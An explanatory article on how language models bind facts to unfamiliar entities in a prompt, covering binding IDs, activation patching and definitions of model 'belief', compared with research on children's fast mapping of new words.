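# How Language Models Bind and Trust Facts About Entities They Never Saw in Training

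## New entities, and the places a model can hold facts about them

A large language model is a program trained on a very large collection of documents to predict text. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its answers. The facts it can recall from those weights are its stored knowledge. This knowledge ends at the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. It also includes little or nothing about most of the people, firms, villages and small events from before that date. Yet people constantly give models text about things missing from their stored knowledge, such as a neighbour's letter, a company's internal report or this morning's news. A model's context is the text it has as input when it answers, including the user's question and any documents or search results.

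A novel entity is a person, place, thing, kind or event about which the training data contained nothing usable. Apart from lucky guesses, whatever a model gets right about a novel entity comes from the context or from applying general knowledge to what the context states. Interpretability researchers, who study models' internal activity, use novel entities to see how a model handles facts it has just been given. Other researchers use them to find out when models make things up.

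### Two strangers and a question

Take two sentences about people who do not exist:

> Mirela Tovash keeps bees in Dunmarrow. Oskar Pell repairs clocks in Veyle.

Suppose a user adds the question "Where does Oskar live?" Most readers would answer Veyle. To give the same answer, a model has to connect "Oskar" with "Oskar Pell" and keep Veyle with him and Dunmarrow with Mirela. Keeping each attribute (a property that a text states of an entity) attached to its own entity is called binding. The model also has to infer that Oskar lives where he works, because the passage says only where he repairs clocks, and he might live elsewhere.

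The town of Veyle and its clock repairer are both fictitious, but a real river called the Veyle runs through eastern France. A model may well have stored facts about the river, and none of them apply to Oskar's town.

### Four ways for an entity to be new

Experimenters like invented entities because nobody can have written about them. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made more than 60,000 by taking real terms and names apart and recombining the pieces. They turned "Nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry" and joined "Methods in", a common opening for conference names, to the fragment "Intelligent Human". They then searched for each result in a web-scale collection of text and discarded any they found. They acknowledge that this check can miss things that exist but don't appear in the collection, which stops in 2023. For *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026),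 researchers searched the web for each of their made-up names, including Rhaela Durcett and the Dornwick Plateau, and found no match.

Sherlock Holmes is fictional, but he is not a novel entity, because training data contains a great deal about him. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore separates synthetic statements about things that appear in no model's training data from statements drawn from published fiction.

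A real but very rare entity, such as a disease with a handful of recorded cases, may appear too few times in the training data for a model to learn usable facts about it. Jung and Gonen counted a concept as rare if it had at most 15 matches in their text collection, and as common if it had at least 500. Across 64 combinations of model, dataset and question type, covering eight models, the rate of declining to answer about invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with the rate for rare concepts and at only 0.322 with the rate for common ones. That makes invented names a reasonable stand-in for rare real ones, but seven of the models were small open models and the eighth was Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the result may not hold for current systems.

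Something that appeared after the knowledge cutoff can be world-famous and still be new to the model. In January 2026 the magazine *Wired* asked ChatGPT about the United States' capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, hours after it happened. ChatGPT's reply began, "That didn't happen." According to *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, that version of ChatGPT had a cutoff of September 2024, so the capture was new to the model, although Maduro was not. Two days after the capture, the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, asked the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The weights had almost certainly not changed in two days, but the context now included search results.

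The hardest case to notice is a familiar name that belongs to a new person. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) gave five chat models of that period Wikipedia passages about people who shared a name and asked for a biography. One model wrote a biography of Dick Hanley that combined the birth year of a swimmer (1936) with the death year of a man in American football (1970). The biography was false, even though every statement in it was true of some Dick Hanley. Four of the five models tended to mix people up in this way. Newer models have the same problem when they are given only the name. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), a benchmark of historical people from the Mongol world, includes five items in which two different people have an identical name. It reports that all five models tested scored zero on these items from names alone. When given source passages, one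 of them, Sol, got four right and abstained on the fifth. Five items is a tiny sample, but the zero scores hardly need a larger one, since spelling can't distinguish two identical names.

### Why these cases look alike from inside

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model has two things to draw on in each run, its weights and the text in the prompt. Whether Mirela Tovash exists is a fact outside both. If she were a real beekeeper whom no training document mentions, or if she had been born after the cutoff, the weights and the prompt would be the same, so the model would compute the same probabilities for its answer.

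Real cases are less clear-cut. A name that occurred five times in training may have left some information in the weights. A date in the text can show that an event came after the cutoff, and an invented name can look slightly odd. Jung and Gonen's human raters found their generated entities as plausible as rare real ones but less specific. When a new entity shares a familiar name, the weights hold facts about the name's earlier bearer, so the new entity looks familiar too. A search tool can help separate these cases by adding to the context. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often correctly declined to answer about invented concepts, probably because the search found nothing.

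Because a model can't directly check whether an entity exists, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, define familiarity by what the model can recall. They asked models about real players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as "known" if the model got at least two attributes right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and dropped the cases in between. They concede that a lucky guess can put an entity in the wrong group, but the definition covers both rare and recent entities. When they tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' cutoff, the internal activity that marks unknown names (one form of familiarity signal) appeared more often.

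### From tokens to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which first split text into tokens. A token may be a whole word or part of one. Lincroft and colleagues note that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. "Tovash" will therefore very likely take several. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers that each revise it. The list at one token and one layer is called an activation.

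Inside each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between tokens, and a small neural network then processes each token separately. A token can draw on itself and on earlier tokens, but not on later ones. The activations at "Dunmarrow" can therefore hold information about Mirela, but those at "Mirela" cannot hold anything about Dunmarrow, which comes later. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final token into a probability for every token it could produce next. It selects one, adds it to the text and runs again. For the model to produce "Veyle", the relevant part of Oskar's sentence has to reach that final activation by some route.

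Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe training in two phases. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token of existing documents, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually followed more likely. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training, which they call fine-tuning, then makes the model more conversational, for example by rewarding answers that people rate highly. A base model that receives an unfamiliar name, as in "Oskar Pell was born in", continues the sentence, whereas developers often train chat models to say that they lack the information. Google did so with Gemma 2, the main family of models that Ferrando and colleagues studied.

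A model's weights ordinarily stay the same from one conversation to the next, but the model computes new activations for every text. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) conclude in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that when a text makes a pairing for the first time, the model must represent it in its activations, because the weights cannot contain it. Many answers require both activations and weights. In one of Feng and Steinhardt's test passages, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To answer that Bob lives in Bangkok, the model takes the link between Bob and Thailand from the context and the name of Thailand's capital from its weights. In Oskar's case, the weights contribute nothing to the answer unless the model draws on what it has stored about the river.

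### Activation patching on the clock repairer

The pairing of Oskar with Veyle must sit somewhere among the activations, and there are a great many of them. Activation patching is a way to search. The experimenter copies activations from one run of a model into another and watches what happens to the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise starting with two prompts that differ in some key fact and match in everything else. Here the second prompt could put Oskar's clocks in Lisbon. The experiment then takes three runs:

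1. Run the model on the Lisbon version, with the question at the end, and save the activations.
2. Run it on the Veyle version and note the answer, which should be Veyle.
3. Run the Veyle version again, but at the town's name, at one chosen layer, overwrite the activation with the one from the Lisbon run.

If the answer becomes Lisbon, the copied activation was enough to determine the town. If it stays Veyle, the information was somewhere else, perhaps because attention had already passed it to later tokens. Researchers repeat the procedure over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts. The two town names must have the same number of tokens, or the positions will not line up. Feng and Steinhardt avoided this problem by using names and countries that were each one token long.

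The direction of copying affects what a patch can show. Copying an activation from a run that shows some behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient for the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, disrupting one of them changes nothing, and a careless experimenter will conclude that it plays no part. Some models also have backup components that become active when the usual ones fail. A patch also detects only what differs between the two prompts, so the Veyle and Lisbon pair can be used to locate the activations that represent the town, but not those that make the model answer with a place.

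### What a single answer can hide

The answer "Veyle" depends on several abilities, and each can fail while the others work. Many models bind facts to entities with internal tags that researchers call binding IDs. A model that binds badly will output "Dunmarrow" instead. Another may bind correctly but show no internal sign that the name Oskar Pell is new. A third may infer details the passage doesn't support, such as that Oskar has a workshop by the river and forty years in the trade. A model can also name the town without presenting the claim as true, as in "According to the passage, Veyle." A test that scores only the final word will miss most of these differences, so researchers need separate experiments on whether a model binds a fact, whether it registers that the name is new, what it adds, and how far it accepts what the text states.

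Now suppose the user asks when Oskar was born. Neither the context nor the weights can supply a date. A model that replies "1958" confabulates, meaning it states invented information as fact. Many papers call this hallucination. A model that replies that the passage gives no date abstains, meaning it declines to provide the requested fact. Ferrando and colleagues distinguish abstention from refusals on safety grounds.

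Scoring is easy when the entity is invented and the prompt contains only its name. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, counts any information about such an entity as hallucination, and Jung and Gonen count every reply that does not abstain. This rule doesn't work when the prompt also includes a passage about the entity, because the passage supports the answer "Veyle" even though the man it describes does not exist.

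Models also abstain in different ways, which Jung and Gonen sorted into five kinds. A model may admit uncertainty, ask for more context, guess that the user made a typo and discuss something else, or speculate from the parts of the name. It may also decline to give a detail, such as a date, while still assuming that the entity exists. They checked 64 abstentions by hand, and in 17.2% the model declined and then offered false or invented information about something related.

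### "Belief" and "trust" as descriptions of behaviour

Researchers often write that a model "believes" a passage, and many use the word in a limited sense. Feng and Steinhardt say a model believes a context when its answers agree with it. They explain in a footnote that this is shorthand and that they aren't claiming models have beliefs in the way people do. They would say the patched model "believes" the Lisbon passage if it answered every question as though Oskar worked in Lisbon, and would call it "confused" if its answers fitted no possible passage.

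Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, also define belief by behaviour, but their test is stricter. They placed a false fact in a labelled slot in the prompt and counted a response as belief only if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions, the small model Qwen3-8B had a belief rate of 0.09 before any special training. When it did go along with a fact, it almost always said where the fact came from, and Feng and Steinhardt's looser definition would count many of those responses as belief. Two papers can therefore report very different amounts of belief for similar behaviour. The stricter test suits the paper's goal of making a model treat a planted fact as its own knowledge. It fits novel entities less well, because a model that attributes a fact about Oskar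 Pell to the prompt is correct about the source. Even after training, the models tended to attribute facts dated after the cutoff to the context, which Sutradhar and Roger put down to the lack of any prior knowledge of the events.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether the word "belief" helps predict what a model will do. They used three settings, with 500 cases in each and 16 questions or decisions per case. For each case, they estimated a degree of belief, expressed as a single number, from some of the model's responses and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked the responses correctly about 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, and did much less well for weaker ones. Two of the settings, kidney-disease screening and the party game Werewolf, involve a patient or a player whom the model learns about from the prompt,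 which is close to Oskar's situation. This is decent evidence that "belief" can be a useful summary of how a strong model treats somebody it has only just read about.

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model instead. They would call an internal representation belief-like to the degree that it meets four requirements: accuracy, coherence (it should not mark both a sentence and its negation as true), uniformity across subjects, and use (the model draws on it when producing output). Accuracy helps little with an invented person, since there is no fact about Oskar outside the passage to check against. Coherence and use still apply, so one can ask whether a model that places Oskar in Veyle also gives Veyle as his postal address.

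"Trust" works the same way. A model trusts a source to the extent that the model's answers follow what the source states. It trusts one source more than another if the same claim changes its answers more when it comes from the first. This definition doesn't require the model to have any attitude towards the source. A model may follow the passage about Oskar Pell merely because nothing in its weights supports a different answer.

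## How children learn a new word or fact from one hearing

Young children constantly hear new words and facts that they must attach to the right thing with little stored knowledge to help them, as a model must with Oskar Pell. Psychologists use the term fast mapping for the first, partial link a child forms between a new word or fact and its object after one or a few exposures. Their experiments are useful for thinking about models because they distinguish working out what a new word refers to from remembering it later.

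### The chromium tray

The term goes back to Carey and Bartlett's *Acquiring a Single New Word* (1978), which studied what three-year-olds pick up from a word that nobody is trying to teach them. During an ordinary nursery activity, such as setting up for snacks, a teacher took a child aside, mentioned two trays and said, "Bring me the chromium one. Not the red one, the chromium one." The chromium tray was olive green, a colour that most of the children already called by another name, usually green or brown. A child could fetch the correct tray without paying attention to "chromium", since "not the red one" was enough to identify it.

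Nineteen children, aged three years to three years ten months, heard the word once in this way. Seven to ten days later, a research assistant showed them nine colours and asked for the blue one, the chromium one and the yellow one. Eight of the 19 chose olive for chromium. Six of 20 other children who had never heard the word also chose olive, probably because it looked like the odd one out; random guessing would have produced about two. The gap between 8 in 19 and 6 in 20 is too small to be evidence that hearing the word affected the children's choice.

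Other questions gave slightly better evidence. The assistant asked whether various words were colours, and eight children understood the task. Four of them accepted "chromium" and rejected "tearval", a nonsense word they had never heard. When asked to name the colour olive, one child said "crum".

Ten weeks after the first test, the children heard "chromium" twice more, and a week or so later the assistant tested them again. Ten now chose olive. Only one child could say the word, knew that it was a colour and picked the right shade. Two treated "chromium" as another word for green. A few seemed to know that olive had a name of its own but could not say it, and said things like "I forgot". Eight showed no sign of having learned anything. Carey and Bartlett concluded that a child learns only a small part of what there is to know about a word from the first encounter, and learns the rest slowly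 over many later ones, a process they called "extended mapping".

Later accounts often make the result sound stronger than it was. Vlach and Sandhofer (2012), in *Fast mapping across time*, write that a majority of the children still linked "chromium" to olive green after a week, but only eight out of 19 did. Swingley (2010), in *Fast Mapping and Slow Mapping in Children's Word Learning*, gives a harsher account that is closer to the data, writing that fewer than one child in ten appeared to have connected the word with its intended meaning. He adds that Carey and Bartlett were impressed by the more modest finding that children made a mental entry for the word after very little exposure and kept it for days.

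### A koba and a present from an uncle

Fast mapping might be a special capacity for learning words, or it might be ordinary memory applied to words. In 1997 Markson and Bloom compared the two possibilities by teaching three- and four-year-olds and adults either a name or a fact. *Young children retain fast mapped object labels* (Holland, Simpson and Riggs, 2015) describes the design. Participants saw four familiar objects and six new ones. In one condition the experimenter named a new object in passing ("let's use the koba"), in another the experimenter mentioned where it came from ("let's use the thing my uncle gave me"), and in a third participants saw a sticker on it.

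A few minutes later, children and adults did extremely well in all three conditions. After a month, both groups could still pick out the koba and the uncle's present, but the children did no better than chance at putting the sticker back where it belonged, so children don't keep everything they learn in one go. Coming from somebody's uncle is an attribute, like living in Veyle, and it tells a child nothing about what kind of thing the object is. Children still remembered it for a month, as they did the name, which is evidence against a memory system reserved for words.

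Vlach and Sandhofer used the same procedure and found much weaker retention. They had 54 three-year-olds and 54 university students measure six new objects with items such as a ruler or a row of pennies, and the experimenter said "Let's measure the koba" once. A different experimenter then put all ten objects on the table and asked for the koba. A third of each age group took this test immediately, a third after a week and a third after a month. Most of the children and nearly all of the adults were right at the immediate test. Both age groups did significantly worse after a week and after a month, and they forgot fastest at the beginning, as people usually do.

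They attribute the conflict to the design of earlier experiments, which often helped the children remember. Some experimenters made the named object stand out from the rest or repeated its name, in one case up to nine times. Others had the children say the word or reminded them of it just before the test. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much any one of these aids contributed to Markson and Bloom's result.

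The kind of word also affects how long children remember it. Holland and colleagues taught 354 three- and four-year-olds the word "koba" as the name of an object, a colour, a shape or a texture. When they first heard the word, between 76 and 90% of the children picked the right item, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. After five minutes, every group still did better than chance. After a week, only the children who had learned "koba" as the name of an object did. Carey and Bartlett's test of a colour word after a week was therefore one of the harder cases.

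### Choosing an object and remembering its name

Younger children show the difference between choosing and remembering most clearly. Horst and Samuelson (2008), in *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants*, gave two-year-olds a series of trials that each included familiar objects and a new one. When the experimenter asked for a familiar object ("get the block"), the children chose correctly 73% of the time, according to Kucker and Samuelson (2010) in *Object and Word Familiarization Differentially Boost Retention in Fast-Mapping*. When she used a made-up name ("get the roke"), they chose the new object 69% of the time, the same paper reports.

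Five minutes later the children saw three objects, two they had already matched with names and one they had seen but nobody had named. All three were equally new, so the children could no longer find the right one by picking whichever looked strange, and they did no better than chance. In a shorter version with a single new name, 12 of 20 children chose the right object at first, but only three of those 12 could find it again after the break, compared with about four expected from guessing.

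Psychologists distinguish referent selection, which is working out which object a new word refers to, from retention, which is remembering that link later. A test that asks a child for "the roke" and stops once the child hands over the right object measures only referent selection. The child can work out the answer from the objects on the tray without forming a lasting memory of it.

Some help can improve children's memory for new names. Horst and Samuelson found that children remembered the first four names of a session if the experimenter also named each object directly. Kucker and Samuelson let some children play with the new objects for a minute or two beforehand, and 10 of the 13 who then made the right choice still knew the name five minutes later. Among children who had heard the new words in advance, 6 of 18 did, as did 8 of 18 with no preparation. The groups were small, but the result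 held (10 of 14) when the experimenters used toys that the children had not picked as favourites, so the children weren't just choosing the toy they liked best. Children who already know what an object looks like may have less to learn when they hear its name.

Two-year-olds can evidently remember a new name through a session under some conditions. In *Rapid fast mapping abilities in 2 year olds*, researchers gave children three seconds to work out which object a new word meant and point to it. In a final trial that showed all the newly named objects together, the children could still find the one the experimenter asked for. Researchers disagree about how much help children this age need to remember a new name.

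### Why the dax is the whisk

The children in these experiments had to work out that "roke" meant the new object. Lewis, Cristiano and colleagues (2020) describe a typical trial in *The role of developmental change and linguistic experience*. A child sees a ball, which she can name, and a whisk, which she can't. An adult says, "Show me the dax." "Dax" could be another word for a ball, but most children choose the whisk. This tendency to apply a new word to the object they can't yet name is called the mutual exclusivity effect.

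Psychologists disagree about the reasoning that leads to the choice:

- The child may assume from the start that each object has only one name. The ball already has one, so the dax must be the whisk.
- The child may reason about the speaker, as in a version that Halberda (2003) describes in *The development of a word learning strategy*: an adult who wanted the ball would have said "ball".
- The child may simply match new words with nameless things, without ever ruling out the ball.
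- The child may have learned from experience with language that different words usually have different meanings.

All four predict that she will hand over the whisk, so one successful trial can't distinguish them. Differences between children are more informative. Lewis and colleagues combined 146 results from 48 papers and found an average effect of 1.27 standard deviations, which is very large for experimental psychology. The effect grew with age. In Halberda's experiment, as they summarise it, 14-month-olds favoured the familiar object, 16-month-olds showed no preference and 17-month-olds favoured the new one. An assumption fully present from birth would not produce that pattern on its own.

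Experience with language seems to account for part of the growth. Lewis and colleagues tested 154 two- and three-year-olds on a tablet. Those with larger vocabularies made the inference more often, and age did not improve the prediction once vocabulary was taken into account. Vocabulary could reflect some other difference between children, so in a second experiment the researchers varied how much experience the children had with the familiar object's name, and more experience produced a stronger effect.

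Children who grow up with several languages, and so regularly hear two names for one thing, showed a weaker effect in the combined results (0.57, with a margin of error that includes zero). This would be expected if children learn the one-name rule from what they hear. Some evidence also counts against the view that children must reason about the speaker. A mixed group that included autistic children, who may find such reasoning harder, succeeded at the task, though less strongly than other children of the same age. But the group also included deaf children and late talkers, so its results can't isolate the role of reasoning about the speaker. More than one of the explanations may be true.

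The same puzzle can arise in a text. Suppose a hammer and a brass thing with three arms lie on Oskar's bench, and he picks up the veltch. A reader will probably assume the veltch is the brass thing. But a strict rule that each thing has only one name would work poorly in most texts, because writers often refer to one person in several ways. Oskar Pell may become "the clock repairer" in the next sentence and "the old man" in the one after that. A model that treated every new description as a new person would mistake him for three people.

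### Learning a name without changing the weights

When a model reads about Oskar and answers "Veyle", its weights don't change. This is close to referent selection, since the model picks the right answer from the passage. The nearest thing to retention is a change in the weights that lets the model answer without the passage.

Researchers were trying to build programs that could learn a word from one example well before today's language models. *Distributional Modeling on a Diet* (Wang, Roller and Erk, 2017) takes an example sentence from earlier work: "We found a cute, hairy wampimuk sleeping behind the tree." People who read it usually guess that a wampimuk is an animal. The paper's simplest program first learns which properties go with which grammatical contexts, for example that things people cook are often edible. For each possible property of the new word, it then keeps a count α of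 evidence that the property applies and a count β of evidence that it does not. Both counts start at 1, and the estimated probability that the property applies is α / (α + β).

Suppose the new word appears once, as the object of "cook". The program draws an imaginary example of a cooked thing and updates the counts. If the example is edible, the estimate for "edible" rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and if not, it falls to 1/3. Like a child's first entry for "chromium", the record is sketchy, and later sentences can add to it. Wang and colleagues found that one-shot learning improved when the program had also learned more general patterns, such as which contexts are similar and which properties tend to occur together.

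Hill, Tieleman and colleagues (2020), in *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow*, came closer to the experiments with children. At DeepMind, they trained an agent, here a program that sees and moves around a simulated room. Each episode had two phases:

1. The agent explored a room containing three objects. When it looked at one, it received a sentence such as "This is a dax."
2. The objects moved to new places and the agent received an instruction such as "Pick up a dax." It earned a reward for lifting the right object.

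The environment randomly reassigned nonsense names to objects in every episode, so a dax could be a cup in one and a teddy bear in the next. To succeed consistently, the agent had to remember which name went with which object and use that information a few moments later.

After a billion training steps, an agent built on a transformer chose correctly 98% of the time if it was also trained to reconstruct the images it saw. Without that extra task it scored 32%, about the same as the 33% expected from guessing. An agent with a memory that Hill and colleagues designed, which stored each image under the words that arrived with it, also reached 98% with the extra task. They then tested this second agent with its weights frozen. It learned the names of objects that had never appeared in training almost perfectly if it had trained on 20 different objects, but did far worse if it had trained on only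 three. An agent trained with three objects per room scored about 70% with five objects in the room and about 50% with eight. When it had to apply a new name to a different object of the same kind, it scored about 55%, which rose to 88% after training on that task.

Hill and colleagues call this fast mapping. The agent's use of a new name after one hearing is impressive, but it has little to do with the retention that Carey and Bartlett tested a week later. Remembering which object was the dax in one episode would not help the agent in the next and might hurt. The agent also heard each name while looking at the object, so it never had to use its knowledge of the word "ball" to infer that the new name meant the whisk. It had also practised this one game for a billion steps, whereas the nursery children had no training in fetching trays with strange names.

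One form of meta-learning trains a system on a long series of small learning problems so that it gets better at learning the next. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, suggests that language models may get rapid word learning from meta-learning rather than from ordinary pre-training. He notes that models do learn to learn from examples in their context during pre-training, but typically only with vastly more text than any child hears.

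### Children speed up

Frank's own comparison concerns the slower kind of learning, which lasts after the conversation ends. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank asked how much of this change comes from having heard more language and how much comes from learning more from each hearing.

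He used checklists on which parents had marked the words that their children said. They covered 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word depend on the child's ability minus the word's difficulty:

> odds = exp(θ − δ), where θ = ξ + κ log(t / a₀) + log H

Here δ is the word's difficulty, ξ the child's basic efficiency as a learner, t the child's age, a₀ a fixed reference age and H a constant for waking hours. The important number, κ, sets how fast a child's odds of saying a given word rise with age. Because age enters through a logarithm, the odds are proportional to t to the power κ. If every hearing counted equally at every age, κ would be 1, and the odds would double when the child's age doubled. Frank's estimates ran from 10.6 to 13.3. With κ at 11, doubling the age multiplies the odds by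 2¹¹, or about 2,000.

He then trained GPT-2 models, a small design from 2019, on 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. He tracked how well they predicted each word as training went on, and their values of κ clustered around 1. He also trained separate models on increasing amounts of the same speech, starting from half a million words, and again found no acceleration. Each proportional increase in data removed about the same share of the remaining error.

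The checklists record what children say, not what they understand, so part of the children's acceleration may reflect a growing readiness to talk. Frank also points out that his evidence comes from how well the equations fit, not from an experiment on what causes the speed-up. Children's memory and processing speed improve over these years, and they also use the language they have to learn more. As an example of learning without that help, Carey and Bartlett cite a 1978 dissertation in which children who knew no colour words needed 85 trials on average to learn to say "red". In the chromium study, children who knew only one or two colour words did as well as those who knew nine or more.

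Frank measured how training changes GPT-2's weights, so the result doesn't show that today's much larger models are slow to use a new word in a prompt. A model can learn slowly through training and still handle an unfamiliar word easily within a single text. In a child, the two kinds of learning are connected. A child who works out what "roke" means may remember it, and even a child who forgets the word may retain something, such as the knowledge that olive has a name of its own. A model whose weights stay fixed retains nothing from a correct answer. In a new conversation without the passage, it has no trace of having read about Oskar Pell, so it cannot even report that it has forgotten him.

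Within one conversation, the difference is reversed. The two-year-olds had no record of what the experimenter had said five minutes earlier, while a model still has the sentence about Veyle in its context however long the user takes to ask. If the model answers "Dunmarrow" with that sentence still there, it either failed to use the right part of the text or attached the town to the wrong person, rather than forgetting as a child would.

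## How a model ties a fact to the right entity within a text

A model that places Oskar Pell in Dunmarrow has picked the wrong town from the passage about Mirela and Oskar. To avoid this mistake, the model must track which town goes with which person. A list of the people and towns mentioned is not enough, because it would be the same if the two towns were swapped. Feng and Steinhardt call this the binding problem, and it arises whenever a text describes two or more things of the same kind.

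Attention carries information only forwards through a text, so the activation at "Veyle" could contain Oskar's name, but not the other way round. Alternatively, both activations could carry matching labels, which the model would use to connect them when asked a question. Models use both methods, but the clearest early evidence was for the labels.

### Matching tags

Feng and Steinhardt propose that a model handles such a passage in four steps:

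1. It gives each pair of entity and attribute a tag, the binding ID, which depends only on the pair's place in the sequence. The first pair has tag 0 and the second has tag 1.
2. At the entity's token, the activation holds the entity and its tag.
3. At the attribute's token, the activation holds the attribute and the tag with the same number.
4. When a question names an entity, the model finds the attribute with the matching tag and uses it to answer.

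Mirela and Dunmarrow would have tag 0, and Oskar and Veyle would have tag 1. The name "Oskar" in the question leads to tag 1, which leads to Veyle.

Activations are vectors (lists of numbers), and vectors can be added together. Feng and Steinhardt's hypothesis is that the model does just that:

> activation at the k-th entity = f_E(e) + b_E(k)
>
> activation at the k-th attribute = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

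Here f_E(e) represents the entity, f_A(a) the attribute, and b_E(k) and b_A(k) are the tags. The two tags can be different vectors as long as they match, like the two halves of a cloakroom ticket.

If this is right, the parts should be interchangeable, which Feng and Steinhardt call factorizability. Suppose the second person in another passage is Ana, who lives in Lisbon. "Lisbon" then has tag 1, just as "Veyle" does in Oskar's passage. If an experimenter replaces the activation at "Veyle" with the one at "Lisbon", the model should place Oskar in Lisbon and still place Mirela where it did before.

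Feng and Steinhardt ran this test on LLaMA-30B with their passages about capital cities and got the predicted result. When they replaced both a person and that person's country, the model answered correctly about the new person. When asked about the old person, it spread its probability roughly evenly over the possible answers, as expected if no entity with that name still has a tag.

The account also predicts position independence, meaning that a fact should stay with its entity even if the two move elsewhere in the text. The models in these experiments compute the distance between tokens anew in each layer, so an experimenter can change a token's apparent position without changing its activation. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the apparent positions of the two people's tokens until they had swapped. If position had carried the binding, the answers would have swapped too, but they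 hardly changed. Moving the countries had a small effect, because the model slightly favoured whichever country came later, regardless of whom the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a general bias and correct for it in their accuracy figures.

### Exchanging the tags

The most direct test changes only the tags. Researchers can't read a tag directly from an activation, but they can isolate the difference between two tags by averaging. Feng and Steinhardt averaged activations over 500 samples with different names, then subtracted the first person's average from the second's. The names largely cancel out, which leaves b_E(1) − b_E(0). Adding this difference to the first person's activation and subtracting it from the second person's swaps their tags. The same procedure works for the countries.

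They then measured how often the model's answers still agreed with the original text:

| Change to the activations | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Use random vectors of the same size | 0.97 to 0.98 | 1.00 |

The example of Mirela and Oskar illustrates these results. If Dunmarrow and Veyle swap tags, Dunmarrow has tag 1 and Veyle has tag 0. Oskar still has tag 1, so the model answers Dunmarrow when asked about Oskar. If Mirela and Oskar also swap tags, Oskar and Veyle both have tag 0, and the model correctly answers Veyle again.

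Damage to the activations alone doesn't explain these results. A damaged model choosing between two candidates would be right about half the time, but this one was wrong almost every time because it gave the other person's answer. Making both changes also restored the accuracy, even though it would do more damage than making one. I find it hard to explain the table without something very like tags.

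The tags also carry over between subjects. Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags from passages about three people, which reduced accuracy to about the one in three expected from guessing, and then added tag differences taken from other texts. Differences from the same kind of passage raised accuracy to 0.88, those from sentences about people and their favourite foods to 0.80, and those from sentences about coloured shapes to 0.71. Random vectors left it at 0.31. Tags from a text that listed all the people before all the countries ("Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively") worked almost as well as the original ones (0.87), so a tag does not merely record that two words share a sentence.

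Every sufficiently large model that they examined in the Pythia and LLaMA families used tags, and exchanging the tags had a more reliable effect in larger models. The one exception they found was a model called Tulu-13B, which in a multiple-choice task stored each option and its letter together in a single place, with no separate tag to match.

### A tag is a place in an order

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that a tag's number behaves like a place in an order, with 1 meaning "second", rather than like an arbitrary label. They gave Llama 2 7B and other models passages about seven objects in seven lettered boxes ("The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M...") and asked what one box contained. They then found the direction along which the activations at the box's letter in the question varied most. In the middle layers,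 the activations were arranged along this direction in the order the passage introduced the boxes.

Moving an activation along that line changed the model's answer. The correct answer for Box Z was coffee, the first object. One step changed the answer to the stone, the second object, and two steps changed it to the map, the third. Three steps gave the map again, and four gave the string, the fifth object, so the coat, which was fourth, never came up. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order covers a stretch of the line, so a step of fixed length can stop short of the next stretch or jump over it.

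They also separated order from location by adding opening phrases such as "I will find out that", which move every later word along without changing which box comes first. The direction followed the order closely and had almost no correlation with the number of added words. This resolves an apparent contradiction between Feng and Steinhardt, who write that binding is independent of a word's position in the text, and later papers, which describe a "positional" mechanism based on whether the word's pair is first, second or third.

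Dai and colleagues rewrote the passages so that the objects and boxes were unrelated, as in "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The direction still recorded their order almost as strongly. So the model numbers things whether or not the text relates them, and the number alone can't represent that the apple is in the box. Their analysis covers only activations in the question, so it doesn't show how the model assigns the numbers while it reads the passage.

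### Three ways to find Oskar's town

With two or three pairs, order is enough to explain a model's answers. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tried lists of up to 20 and found that it is not enough there. They distinguish three mechanisms that a model could use to answer "Where does Oskar live?":

- The positional mechanism works out that Oskar belongs to the second group and retrieves the town from the second group.
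- The lexical mechanism uses the name itself and retrieves the town that goes with "Oskar".
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that comes from the answer's own token and leads back to it.

The reflexive mechanism makes more sense when the question is reversed to ask who lives in Veyle. The answer, Oskar, comes before Veyle in the passage, so the activation at "Oskar" contains no information about Veyle for a search to match. But as the model reads, it can carry a pointer to "Oskar" forward to "Veyle". The model then uses the word "Veyle" in the question to retrieve that pointer and follows it back to "Oskar".

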